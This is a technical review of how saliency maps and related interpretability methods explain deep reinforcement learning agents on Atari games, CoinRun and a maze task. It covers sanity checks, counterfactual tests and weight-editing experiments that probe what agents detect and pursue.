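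Their main example is a chess position in which White traps the black queen and a rook with a bishop move. The white queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it from the board makes all of White's moves much worse, so both the blur score and an older score based on Q-values mark it as important. SARFA highlights the pieces involved in the trap and not the white queen. The chess program was Stockfish, which Puri and colleagues could analyse because SARFA, like the blur method, doesn't need access to the agent's internals. They also had three strong players mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA matched those marks better than the two older methods did. However, this test measures agreement with human players, and a program may choose its moves for different reasons.

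Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared SARFA with four other saliency methods on DQN agents for four games. The in-game score was regularly bright on the other methods' maps but not on any SARFA map they looked at. This suggests that changing the digits mostly moves all the Q-values together, which would make the score a poor explanation for bad play on Breakout's second wall.

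Puri and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show that an empty square matters, because it has no piece to remove. Removing pieces can also create positions that the rules forbid. Because the method changes one thing at a time, it can miss information that appears twice in the input. If the agent can locate the ball from either of two clues, hiding either one alone changes nothing, so the map highlights neither.

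### Objects instead of pixels

People don't see Ms. Pac-Man as thousands of pixels, so a map made of objects ought to be easier to read. Iyer, Li and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, find the objects on a screen by comparing it with small template images. The program then paints over each object in the background colour and measures

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

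where s₀ is the screen without the object. Unlike the blur score, this keeps its sign. A positive w marks a "good" object, which raises the expected return, and a negative w a "bad" one, such as a ghost on the agent's path. Iyer and colleagues put the cost at 2k passes for k objects, so a screen with ten objects takes 20 passes, not 256.

In the Ms. Pac-Man example, the agent was about to move right. A gradient map of the screen showed a vague smudge. The object map picked out Ms. Pac-Man and the pellets on the path to the right, and it left the icon for a spare life blank. However, somebody has to supply the templates, and the method can't flag anything that lacks one. It would miss the digits of the score, for example, if nobody had included a template for them. It also has the white queen problem, because an object that changes all the Q-values equally still gets a large w.

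### Tracing the output back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used on their Breakout agents, leaves the input alone. It starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and divides it among the units that produced it, then divides their shares among the units in the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. If a unit has a relevance of 3, and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 2 and 1. In general, unit i in one layer receives

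Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

from the units j in the layer above, where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of i to j. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the Q-value itself. A gradient shows how the Q-value would vary, while this method shows which pixels it came from.

A black pixel has the value 0, so it contributes nothing and would otherwise always get a relevance of 0. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different rule for the bottom layer so that black parts of the screen could get relevance too. This rule distributes relevance according to the squared weights alone. The tunnel in Breakout is a black gap where bricks used to be, so it can be bright on these maps only because of this rule.

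To follow what the agents learned, the researchers saved 200 snapshots of each of their six agents during training and ran them all on the same 500 screens. They divided each object's share of the relevance by its share of the screen's area, so an object that covers 1 per cent of the screen and gets 10 per cent of the relevance scores 10. The ball became important first and the paddle a few snapshots later. The tunnel's relevance began to rise after about 40 snapshots and levelled off around the 80th. In a simpler network, with one fewer layer for combining the patterns it detects, the ball and the paddle soon became important but the tunnel never did, and the network didn't learn to dig one. Since the pattern held across six training runs, this is some of the better evidence in the literature on saliency maps.

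The method also revealed a strange way of playing Video Pinball. The agent never used the flippers, and the maps stayed dark over them throughout the game. It steered the ball by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid a penalty. First it sent the ball through a switch four times to win an extra ball, and the maps were bright over the icons that count these passes. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved from the icons to a switch on the other side, where the agent kept scoring indefinitely. The unused flippers are obvious from watching the game, but the shift away from the icons would be hard to notice without a map. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same method to Atari games and a custom version of Pong.

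### What the blur maps showed about strong players

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three 2,000-frame episodes, using agents that played well above human level. They noted what stood out in the videos but didn't count how often anything happened, so their findings are observations about particular moments.

In Pong, the saliency map was dark over the approaching ball before the agent's winning shot. Once the agent had hit the shot, the map was bright only around the ball. This seems reasonable, since neither paddle could affect the point any more. The dark ball beforehand is harder to interpret, especially since the researchers tested the network's memory and found it most influential just before the ball reaches the paddle.

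Ordinary videos of the agent playing Space Invaders didn't show whether it aimed at particular aliens or just fired at the densest group. The saliency maps suggested that it aimed. First the actor's map lit up over one alien, while the critic's was still bright where the agent had just destroyed another. Then the agent fired, and the critic's map lit up over the new target, apparently because a reward was coming. Both maps were often bright in the space above the ship, which the agent might use to determine whether it has cover or a clear shot.

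In Breakout, the researchers expected possible tunnel locations to be bright from early in the game, but the critic's map was fairly dark. Twenty frames later, the far left of the wall was bright, and it stayed bright for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent switches into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame and leaves it when the tunnel is finished. Zahavy and colleagues had seen something similar on their t-SNE map, where the agent stayed in the digging clusters until it had broken through. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed a possible trigger. Their DQN began to aim at the leftmost bricks when the ball doubled its speed after hitting the third row.

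The switch may be less abrupt than it looks. The blur score grows with the square of the change in the value estimate, so if the estimate becomes ten times as sensitive to the left side of the wall, the map there becomes a hundred times as bright. A steady rise in sensitivity would therefore look sudden on the map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) later tested claims of this kind with counterfactual experiments in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*.

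The team also compared snapshots of the same agents taken ten million frames of training apart. For a fair comparison, they used screens from games that the fully trained agents had played. The Breakout maps were unfocused early in training. Later, the actor's map focused on the ball and paddle, and the critic's on the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes. Half-trained Space Invaders agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming, and their maps were bright over the shield in front of the ship. With more training, the agents began to pick targets, including the valuable ship that crosses the top of the screen.

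### Finding out why an agent plays badly

Saliency maps may be most useful when an agent fails, because a reward curve shows the failure but not its cause. The agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro never exceeded human level, so the researchers used saliency maps to see what the agents responded to.

The saliency maps of several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents were bright along the corridors and dark over the ghosts and Ms. Pac-Man herself. Eating the dots changes how a corridor looks, and the researchers think the agents used this to keep track of where she was. An agent that doesn't respond to ghosts can't avoid them, so the researchers re-examined the rewards. They noticed that the agents received no penalty for being caught by a ghost, although a person would know at once that being caught is bad.

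That diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. An agent that is caught loses all the dots it could have eaten with that life, and a good value estimate would include that loss. So the agent did have an incentive to avoid ghosts, though a distant one. The obvious next step is to subtract points when the agent is caught, retrain it, and see whether the saliency map highlights the ghosts and the score improves. The paper doesn't report this experiment.

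In Frostbite, where the player leaps between moving ice floes, the map was bright over the goal at the top of the screen and dark over the floe where the agent was about to land. In Enduro, it was bright over the distant mountains, perhaps because the agent steered by them, and dark over the car it was about to hit. In the same game, Wang's dueling agent, whose advantage map did light up for a car ahead, scored more than twice as much as a human tester. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different kinds of map, but the difference is in the direction one would expect.

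### Agents that read the answer off the screen

The hint-pixel experiment is the only one of these cases in which anyone knew beforehand what the right map would look like, because Greydanus and colleagues planted the cue themselves.

The hint was a row of small patches along the top of the screen, one for each possible action. Breakout, for example, would have four. Only the patch for the expert agent's most likely move was lit. The new agents were trained by supervised learning, with the expert's moves as the correct answers, and got no reward for playing well.

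The control agents' patches lit up at random, so those agents could predict the expert only from the game itself. Both kinds of agent played equally well in the end, and the researchers could tell them apart only with the saliency maps.

In all three games tested, the maps of the agents with real hints were bright over the patches at the top of the screen, while those of the control agents were bright over the objects in the game. In some frames, the hinted agents' maps were also bright over the ball. Of 31 students who watched videos of the agents, more recognised which agent had the sounder strategy when the videos included these maps.

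This is the strongest result in the paper because the maps highlighted a cue that the researchers knew was there. A t-SNE map of the last hidden layer might not have revealed it. Both kinds of agent had learned to predict the same moves, so their activations may well have grouped the screens by move.

The cue suited the method, however, because a single blur could erase it. If the researchers had hidden the expert's move in the overall brightness of the screen, blurring any one patch would have left the cue almost intact, and the map could have been dark everywhere while the agent still copied the expert. The experiment also lacks a direct check that would have been easy to add, which is to light up the wrong patch during play. This should make a hinted agent lose the ball without affecting a control agent.

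## Does a saliency map show what the agent actually uses?

Researchers seldom test the explanations they draw from saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents and found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, with 46 claims in total. In every claim, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further evidence for only 3 of the 46 claims.

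Two of the three cases came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that their agent had memorised its route through Ms. Pac-Man. They put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past it. In Space Invaders, their agent preferred to fire from the far left, which worked well against a triangular formation of ships. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent still fired from the far left and failed to clear the screen. In the third case, researchers watched a Seaquest agent play more games and confirmed that it mostly died from lack of oxygen.

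The untested claims include all eight that Atrey and colleagues took from Greydanus and colleagues, such as those about the overfitted Pong agent, the aiming in Space Invaders and the "tunneling mode" in Breakout. Some of the other claims can't be tested as they stand. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that their Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. It is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove the misunderstanding, but it would be easy to check whether the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies.

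Atrey and colleagues recommend that anyone making a claim from a saliency map state what is salient on the screen, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results. For the Breakout tunnel, the claim would be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore steers the ball there. This claim can be tested. If the agent recognises tunnels in general, a tunnel in a different place should also be salient, and the agent should steer the ball there.

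### Changing the pixels or changing the game

An Atari game stores its state, such as the ball's position and the remaining bricks, and draws each screen from it. A saliency method alters the screen after the game has drawn it. No state of Breakout produces a half-blurred ball, so none appeared in the network's training. The network's response to one may reveal more about how it handles unfamiliar images than about how it uses the ball.

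In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) found that some of their agents controlling simulated robot arms confused the blurred patch with the target, so the blurring itself caused the bright spot on the map. The researchers replaced the blur with a patch from an average of many frames, which is closer to what the network would normally see there.

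Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- A distortion alters the pixels but not the game. Blurring is one example.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the game but keeps the idea under test. If you mirror the whole Breakout screen, there is still a tunnel with a ball heading towards it.
- A "fat-hand" change alters the idea under test as well. Moving the player to a new place, for instance, also changes its distance from every enemy.

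To make the second kind, they used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose state a researcher can set directly. They trained agents with A2C on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. They then made gradient, blur and object maps of the altered games.

### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

In Breakout, the saliency map was bright over a tunnel in the bricks. The researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, tunnel included. The tunnel became dimmer on the map when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. When they mirrored the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, the bright area did not move to the tunnel's new position. So the brightness depended on the tunnel's position, not just its presence.

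This rules out the idea that the map was bright because the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are. But an agent that always digs in the same place has no reason to learn about tunnels elsewhere, and it could still be aiming at its own tunnel. The experiment also compared only saliency maps. To test the part of the claim about behaviour, the researchers would have had to record where the paddle sent the ball after they moved the tunnel.

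In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. Perhaps the agent had memorised which moves go with which score, since the game is deterministic. The researchers changed the score display in four ways, played 50 samples of each, and followed the first 1,000 steps. They then measured how closely the change in reward at each step matched the change in the map's brightness over the score:

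| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object maps | Correlation, blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Same number throughout the game | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.12 | −0.09 |

All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died earlier, and some did much more damage than others. But the brightness of the score on the saliency map hardly changed, so the map did not indicate which changes would do the most damage. The paper's text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant, although its appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. With this many time steps, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant. The strongest in the table accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation.

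The Amidar result is less damaging to saliency maps than it first looks. The maps marked the score as important, and the agent was sensitive to it, since it played worse when the displayed score was altered. But the maps couldn't show how the agent used the score.

The third claim was that the agent watches for enemies that come close. Atrey and colleagues had the impression that nearby enemies were brighter, so they recorded 1,000 frames and compared each of the five enemies' brightness with its distance from the player. On the object maps, the correlations were weak, and some were positive and others negative. Moving the enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on their brightness.

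The main text passes over the blur maps, which are a more interesting case. In ordinary play, all five enemies were brighter on these maps when they were closer to the player, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one of the five was still statistically significant. The original pattern may have come from something that varies with distance in ordinary play, such as which part of the maze the player is in. Someone who only watched ordinary play could therefore have mistaken the correlation for an effect of distance itself.

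As in Breakout, this experiment measured brightness and not behaviour, so the agent might dodge enemies well even though their brightness on the map doesn't vary with distance. Huber and colleagues raise the related problem that when a claim fails such a test, you can't tell whether the map was wrong or the person misread it.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding ideas to test, but not for explaining what an agent does. That conclusion is fair, though their experiments cover only two games and they describe their choice of agent as arbitrary.

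### Maps that barely depend on the network

A saliency map can be tested more easily, without rewriting the game. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and made the map again. A random network has learned nothing, so a map that shows what the trained network learned should change a great deal.

The test randomized the weights of image classifiers one layer or block at a time, starting at the output. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did Grad-CAM maps, which mark the regions where the last layer of pattern detectors matters most for the chosen output. Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps stayed practically the same even when all the weights were random. It works like a gradient map but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the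 picture much cleaner.

They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still marked parts of the image that looked like sensible evidence.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. Edges often coincide with the objects people expect a network to use, so it is easy to mistake a map of edges for an explanation.

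Some methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results in the classifier experiments. A bird was still recognisable on their maps after several blocks of the network had been randomised, although the positive and negative values were scrambled. Multiplying by the input can keep shapes from the image visible whatever the weights are. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two pixels. The gradient map is (w₁, w₂), which depends only on the weights, while the multiplied map is (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If the second pixel is black, x₂ is 0 and the multiplied map is dark there for any weights. Atari screens are mostly black, so the ball and the paddle would stand out on such maps even if the agent had learned nothing.

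Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units below it layer by layer, has a similar problem. A popular variant divides relevance only among inputs that raised a unit's activation. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) shows that the more layers this rule passes through, the less the result depends on the relevance values it started from.

A tiny network with two units per layer shows why. Suppose each unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40 per cent to the other one:

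| | All relevance starts at unit 1 | All relevance starts at unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| After one layer | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| After two layers | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| After three layers | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

If the two units at the top stood for "left" and "right", the maps for the two actions would be almost identical after three layers. Negative shares could keep the maps different, but this variant drops those shares. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) tries to explain why the same rule still gives clear pictures. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes another fault. It rewrites a network without changing any of its outputs, and the rule then moves nearly all the relevance to parts of the image that are disconnected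 from the output.

Atari networks have only about five layers, so the blending is probably milder there than in the deep image classifiers these papers discuss. But a map's clarity is not evidence that it is correct.

### How the methods for agents did

Huber and colleagues also ran the random-weights test on their DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, with 1,000 screens per game. They tested five methods: the blur method; SARFA, which counts only effects specific to the chosen action; occlusion, which covers one small square at a time; and RISE and LIME, two general-purpose methods that hide many regions at once in random combinations.

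Most of the maps changed as they should. The most important exception here is the blur method, whose maps changed little when the researchers randomized the output layer. This is a serious fault because the output layer turns the network's activations into a choice of action. Covering patches with black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. The maps became far more sensitive to the output layer when the researchers scored only the change in the chosen action's Q-value instead of the changes in all the Q-values.

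A likely reason is that the blur score adds up the squared changes in all the outputs. If a blur changes the last hidden layer's activations a lot, almost any output weights, even random ones, will produce large changes in some of the outputs. The score therefore mostly measures how much the blur changed the hidden layer.

Passing the random-weights test only shows that a map depends on the network. To check whether the bright pixels are the ones that matter, Huber and colleagues covered the whole screen, then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the brightest on the map. If the map is right, the network's output for the chosen action should recover quickly. They measured the recovery of both the action's Q-value and its advantage, calculated here as the Q-value minus the average Q-value of all the actions.

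The table gives the results for the advantage when the cover was black. Higher is better. The random map is a baseline whose brightness is assigned by chance.

| Game | Random map | Blur | SARFA with black patches | SARFA with blurred patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.06 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.23 |
| Breakout | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Frostbite | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| Space Invaders | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

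A saliency method did well when its way of hiding pixels suited the test's way of hiding them. SARFA with black patches clearly outscored the blur method when the test covered pixels in black. When the test used random pixels instead, the score of SARFA with black patches in Ms. Pac-Man fell to −0.74, below the random map's −0.22, while SARFA with blurred patches scored 1.12. For predicting the Q-value, occlusion was generally the strongest, but again only when its colour suited the cover.

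Huber and colleagues conclude that no method can identify the most relevant part of the screen in general. Each method can only help answer a narrower question, such as which visible objects affected the choice of action, and researchers should decide on the question before choosing a method. They also warn against the usual practice of adjusting a method's settings until the maps look reasonable. To avoid doing this themselves, they tried 4,918 combinations of settings.

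The test has the same weakness as the maps it judges, because no game produces a mostly covered screen. The agents sometimes gave a fully covered screen a higher value than the original. The scores are useful for ranking methods under stated conditions, but they can't show what an agent relies on in ordinary play.

### Faults that rewards hide

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, defend saliency maps as a debugging tool. Their main example is a DQN-style agent for Seaquest that earned a high reward by staying at one depth and shooting left or right at whatever appeared there. In its guided backpropagation maps, a fish at the agent's depth was much brighter than fish at other depths. They concluded that the agent had memorised its behaviour and would struggle if the fish began to swim diagonally.

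The maps fit that explanation, but Rosynski and colleagues don't report changing how the fish move. A video would also show that the submarine never leaves its depth. The map also shows that the network hardly reacts to fish elsewhere, which a video couldn't show, because an agent can stay put while its network still reacts to them.

Their debugging cases are more convincing. One faulty network scored 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest, about as many as a correct one, so its rewards did not reveal the fault. The network had separate streams for the state value and the advantages, and the gradients of the value stream were strong but chaotic. This led the researchers to two programming errors there, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the streams. In another network, the gradients vanished at a particular type of layer. When the researchers replaced those layers, the higher parts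 of the network immediately began to learn. This is a proper intervention, because removing the cause suggested by the map had the expected effect.

They also found that one of their methods picked out objects on the screen after 325 games, while the rewards didn't show that the agent was learning until about 1,500 games. That could save days of computing, although a network that detects objects may still not learn how to respond to them.

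Rosynski and colleagues also dispute the finding that guided backpropagation acts like an edge detector, at least for agents. Their Seaquest maps are some evidence for their view, because they don't mark every fish, as a pure edge detector would. But the listed experiments don't include randomising a network's weights, the test that guided backpropagation had failed. Rosynski and colleagues also looked for a link between the Grad-CAM maps and the agents' actions, and found none. So even by their own account, the maps show more about what a network detects than about why it acts.

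### Counting attention during training

The most thorough reply to the critics is *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Charlotte Beylier and four colleagues posted in November 2025 and have since revised. They measure how much of a map's total relevance falls on each object, rather than interpreting a few striking frames. If the ball's pixels hold 30 per cent of the relevance, the agent's "attention" to the ball is 30 per cent. This measure is unrelated to the attention modules that some networks contain.

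Beylier and colleagues average these shares over the same 50 screens throughout training. Lapuschkin and colleagues had done something similar for the objects in Breakout, but Beylier and colleagues also compare different algorithms and rewards, then test whether differences in attention predict differences in behaviour.

They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods. DQN and its relative QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible returns instead of one average, learn values. Early in training, all four kinds of agent shifted their attention in Breakout from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. Later they diverged:

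| Algorithm | Score, roughly | Attention to bricks, roughly | After the bricks changed colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C and PPO | 400 | 20% | Little change |
| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | Near-total collapse |
| DQN | 200 | 60% | Near-total collapse |

QR-DQN's reward curve ended at about the same height as those of A2C and PPO, so the curve could not have revealed QR-DQN's weakness, but the attention shares did. Recolouring the score display and the wall changed a similar number of pixels and had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so it is unlikely that the value-based agents fail whenever the picture changes.

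DQN and QR-DQN differ from the other two algorithms in many ways besides attention, so comparing the pairs doesn't show where the weakness comes from. Beylier and colleagues suspected the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training and the other two lack. They trained new agents with buffers of different sizes. With larger buffers, attention to the bricks rose from about 25 to about 60 per cent. DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks, but the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. They averaged only three agents for each size, but varying the buffer size within one algorithm gives much better evidence of the cause than comparing different algorithms.

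For more control, they built their own version of Pong with a second ball. In one variant, the second ball earned nothing, and agents attended mostly to the first ball but kept some attention on the second. In another, the first ball kept its normal rules, but the agent gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. Attention then moved to the second ball, perhaps because hitting a ball earns a reward sooner than getting it past the opponent.

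They then gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which the agent could reach only one of the balls. The agents most often went for the ball that had received the most attention. Agents with the useless ball still sometimes went for it. In a control experiment with newly trained agents, swapping the balls' colours left the pattern of attention unchanged.

This is a good test because the trials measure choices without using a saliency map. It also shows how the maps could expose a badly chosen reward, since a designer who wanted the agent to win at Pong would want to know that it was mostly following the other ball.

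The last experiment used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agent saw a coloured display and had to press the button of the same colour. It received images and proprioception, the body's information about things like joint positions. When the buttons were always in the same places, it relied more on proprioception than on vision, much as a person can type without looking at the keys. When Beylier and colleagues moved the buttons by up to 10 centimetres during training, the agents attended significantly more to the buttons.

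They interpret this as a sign that the original agents had overfitted to fixed positions. This is their weakest result. The agents with moving buttons averaged −4.5, against 76.4 for the others, so the researchers were comparing agents that had learned the task with agents that mostly hadn't. When they repeated the analysis with gradient maps, the difference was in the same direction but the statistical test was inconclusive. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the successful agents and see whether they press the old positions.

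### What the new method repairs and what it still assumes

Measuring attention on a fixed set of screens leaves researchers much less freedom to pick a convincing frame and tell a story about it. It also partly addresses the random-weights test. Every agent starts training with random weights, so comparing its first attention profile with its last is like running that test in reverse. The screens and their edges are identical both times, but the profiles changed a lot during training, so they can't reflect only what is on the screen.

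The size of an object still affects its share of the attention. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the ball's size in their Pong game, the ball received more attention even before training. So 60 per cent of attention on the bricks does not necessarily mean that the bricks drive 60 per cent of the decision. Comparing that figure with the 20 per cent for A2C and PPO is safer, because the bricks were the same size for all four algorithms.

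A harder problem is that somebody has to label the objects in advance. For Breakout, the labels were the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. There was no label for a tunnel, so the method can't show whether an agent recognises one. It would also have missed the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues planted, unless someone had labelled them. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that labels leave out relations such as distance and speed, which an agent may need to return a ball. They also used only screens where every labelled object was present and none overlapped, which excludes some of the moments when objects meet.

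Their main maps come from relevance propagation. For the Atari and Pong agents, they used the variant that drops negative contributions. They preferred it partly because it puts most of the relevance on objects. In their Pong game, gradient maps, smoothed gradient maps and blur maps all put more than 60 per cent of the relevance on the background. But focusing on objects is an advantage only if the agents ignore the background. An agent might well use empty space, as the Space Invaders agent seemed to do above its ship, and maps that highlight mostly objects would then be misleading.

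Beylier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with the three other methods and treat agreement as support for their findings. All four methods showed the value-based agents' strong preference for bricks and the same favourite ball in each Pong variant. However, the methods are not independent. The smoothed maps are averages of gradient maps, and relevance propagation is closely related to gradients, so three of the four could share an error.

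The saliency methods also disagreed in places. Smoothed gradients exaggerated the importance of the bricks for A2C and PPO. In Pong, the three alternative methods highlighted the agent's score display much more than relevance propagation did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that blurry maps let brightness spill over from the paddle when it is near the score. That is plausible, but the Amidar agent played worse when its score changed, so the display may matter in Pong too. Changing the digits while the Pong agent plays would show which explanation is right.

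The test with recoloured bricks is therefore much stronger evidence for the Breakout claim than the agreement among the maps. The four algorithms also had clearly different attention profiles in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, but Beylier and colleagues did not run a matching test of behaviour in those games. It is still unknown whether the differences there reveal weaknesses like QR-DQN's.

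## How much do the three tools show of memory, planning and goals?

Researchers can more easily judge what a reward curve, t-SNE map or saliency map leaves out when they already know, from other methods, something about how the agent works. They now have such knowledge for a few agents. In the three best cases, they found something specific inside the network, such as a hazard detector, a record of where the goal is, or a plan. They then changed it and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed as predicted.

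*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) ranks evidence about neural networks on three levels, borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association, intervention and counterfactual. A t-SNE map or an ordinary training curve shows only associations. A blur-based saliency map is an intervention, but only on the input, while the teams in these three cases intervened on the activations or the weights. None of the teams made a reward curve, a t-SNE map and a saliency map of its agent for comparison, so we have to infer what they would have shown from how the tools work.

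### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

For *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin, so its value estimate is roughly its predicted chance of finishing the level.

Their method is related to the saliency map, but it starts from a hidden layer instead of the pixels. The layer has 32 channels, each a grid of activations that responds to one kind of pattern across the screen. The researchers scaled all the activations up from zero to their actual values in ten steps and averaged the gradient of the value estimate over those steps. They then multiplied each activation by its average gradient to find how much it raised or lowered the value estimate. With a further calculation, they picked out the few channels that mattered most. They labeled these channels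 by looking at the pieces of screen that activated each one most strongly, and found coins, buzzsaws and moving enemies.

This let them explain individual failures. In one level, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. Because the network has no memory, it could not take the hidden buzzsaw into account, and the agent drifted into it. In another level, the predicted chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for one step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin.

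To test the labels, the researchers edited the weights. If v is the direction in activation space that responds to buzzsaws, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest alone. In practice this was close to disconnecting a single channel. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted the percentage that it failed, by cause:

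| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible in the game | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits had the effects the labels predicted and very few others. (Enemies can turn round, which may explain the extra collisions with right-moving ones.) But the labels are an incomplete explanation. In the last row, disconnecting the buzzsaw channel hurt the agent only about two-fifths as much as making it unable to see buzzsaws, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

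An ordinary saliency map would probably also have been bright over the buzzsaws, but it could not have shown that one channel accounts for only part of the effect. A t-SNE map would have been less useful, since each dot stands for a whole screen, which may contain a coin, two enemies and a buzzsaw. The original agent's reward curve would look the same however the agent detects buzzsaws, although the test did depend on scores broken down by cause.

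Hilton's method also showed the coin raising the agent's value estimate, but this doesn't establish that the agent's goal is to reach the coin. The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun also tested Hilton's published agent, which mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues had warned of a related problem. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network can divide their effect on the value estimate in different ways. If the estimate ought to rise by 2 points there, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and its predictions in training would be much the same.

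Training may also affect how easy an agent is to interpret. Agents trained on only 100 levels finished nearly all of those levels but fewer than two-thirds of new ones. Two researchers judged about 20 per cent of these agents' features interpretable, compared with about 84 per cent for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective and only partly blind, and Hilton and colleagues call the link between varied training and interpretable features "highly unproven". If the link holds, agents trained on Atari games, which vary little from one play to the next, may be among the harder ones to understand with any tool.

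### A goal that one activation can move

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

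Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model that used only three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, correctly predicted the outcome 82.4 per cent of the time. So the choice was not random, and the researchers concluded that the agent has more than one goal and that the situation determines which it pursues.

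They then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. One layer, about halfway through, has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid corresponding to the maze. They identified 11 channels by eye whose activations were high wherever the cheese was. To check, they replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 per cent. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, plus a little other information.

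Next, they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to a high value. The agent often walked to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. For each target square, they took the geometric mean of the agent's probability of taking the correct step along the route. Over all squares of the smaller mazes, this came to 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong turn only about 3 per cent of the time, so the edits influence the agent but don't fully control it. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than either edit, which means there are cheese detectors the researchers had not found.

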